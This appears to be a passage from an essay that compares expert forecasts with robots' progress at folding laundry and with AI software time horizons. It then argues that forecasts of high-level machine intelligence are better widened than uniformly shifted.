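Robots' success rates have improved quickly. π*0.6 (November 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a control model that improves with practice. The model folded T-shirts and shorts successfully more than 90% of the time, and it fell below that rate on only one test task, a mixed pile of laundry.

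Eight months later, another company, Sunday, reported in *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) that its robot had folded and stacked 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) in homes it had never seen. Sunday's own graders gave 98.3% of the finished folds four or five stars out of five. The robot took a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment, and 2 minutes 15 seconds for a T-shirt. A shop worker probably needs 10 to 20 seconds.

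Other robots are faster, but the evidence is narrower and all the figures come from the companies themselves. Financial News' *Optimizing a Chinese Robot with AI Cuts Clothing-Folding Time by 25 Seconds* (2026) reports that XYZ cut its robot's time from about 50 seconds to about 25, with a 96% success rate. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* gives the closest comparison with a human worker. A machine from the French start-up Gobano Robotics folded towels for 18 hours in an industrial laundry with a claimed success rate of 99.5%, but at only 68% of a human worker's speed. Towels are also much easier to fold than shirts.

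No robot has been shown to match a shop worker's quality and speed on ordinary clothes, so the date forecast in 2016 was too early by four or five years. The date forecast in 2022 may prove about right, because the survey's test of feasibility is lenient and robots that already fold well mainly need to become faster.

Forecasters still seem to expect software milestones too late. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. Even at the slower of METR's two growth rates, the record would pass eight hours in early 2027.

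### Discount, shift or widen?

The late forecasts are a reason to give the HLMI dates less weight, but not to ignore them, because some other estimate would have to take their place. Alexander argues that throwing out the surveys means replacing hundreds of people's guesses with one's own. He points out that almost everyone believes AI is more likely to surpass humans in 20 years than in 20 seconds or 20 millennia, which is already a forecast. He also warns that people who are told "we don't know" tend to hear support for whatever they already believed, whether "soon" or "late".

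Moving every date earlier by the same amount is harder to defend, because it isn't clear how large the shift should be. The median forecast for poker was five years, when the correct answer was zero. Subtracting five years from the HLMI forecast gives a sensible date, but there is no reason to expect an error about a poker milestone that had already been reached to be the same size as an error about all human work. Multiplying the forecasts by a fixed factor doesn't work either, because only a factor of zero corrects the poker forecast, and that would put HLMI in the present.

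The respondents have also corrected much of the error themselves. Their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 18 years earlier between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, so moving the newest date earlier to account for the 2022 errors would partly count the same correction twice.

Shifting every forecast by the same amount would also treat all tasks alike. HLMI arrives only when machines can do every task, so its date depends on the last tasks to be automated. If those involve writing or programming, the record suggests the HLMI forecast is too late. If they involve manual work, the 2016 laundry forecast suggests it could be too early. Installing the wiring in a new house is one of four tasks with forecasts so distant that Grace and colleagues plot them on a separate, longer scale. An advance in chatbots would bring that milestone closer only if it also applied to robots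 or helped researchers build better ones.

Widening the range fits the evidence better. AI did a quarter of the 2022 tasks before their 10% dates, when only about one in ten should have been done, so respondents gave too little probability to early success. Laundry and Angry Birds are reasons to keep a long tail of late dates too. How much to widen the HLMI forecast is a matter of judgment, because Alexander's 10% dates describe a typical respondent, while the HLMI forecast averages everybody's curves, which already spreads it out. The 2023 forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, but the 2047 date combines two forms of the question that separately give about 2040 and about 2057.
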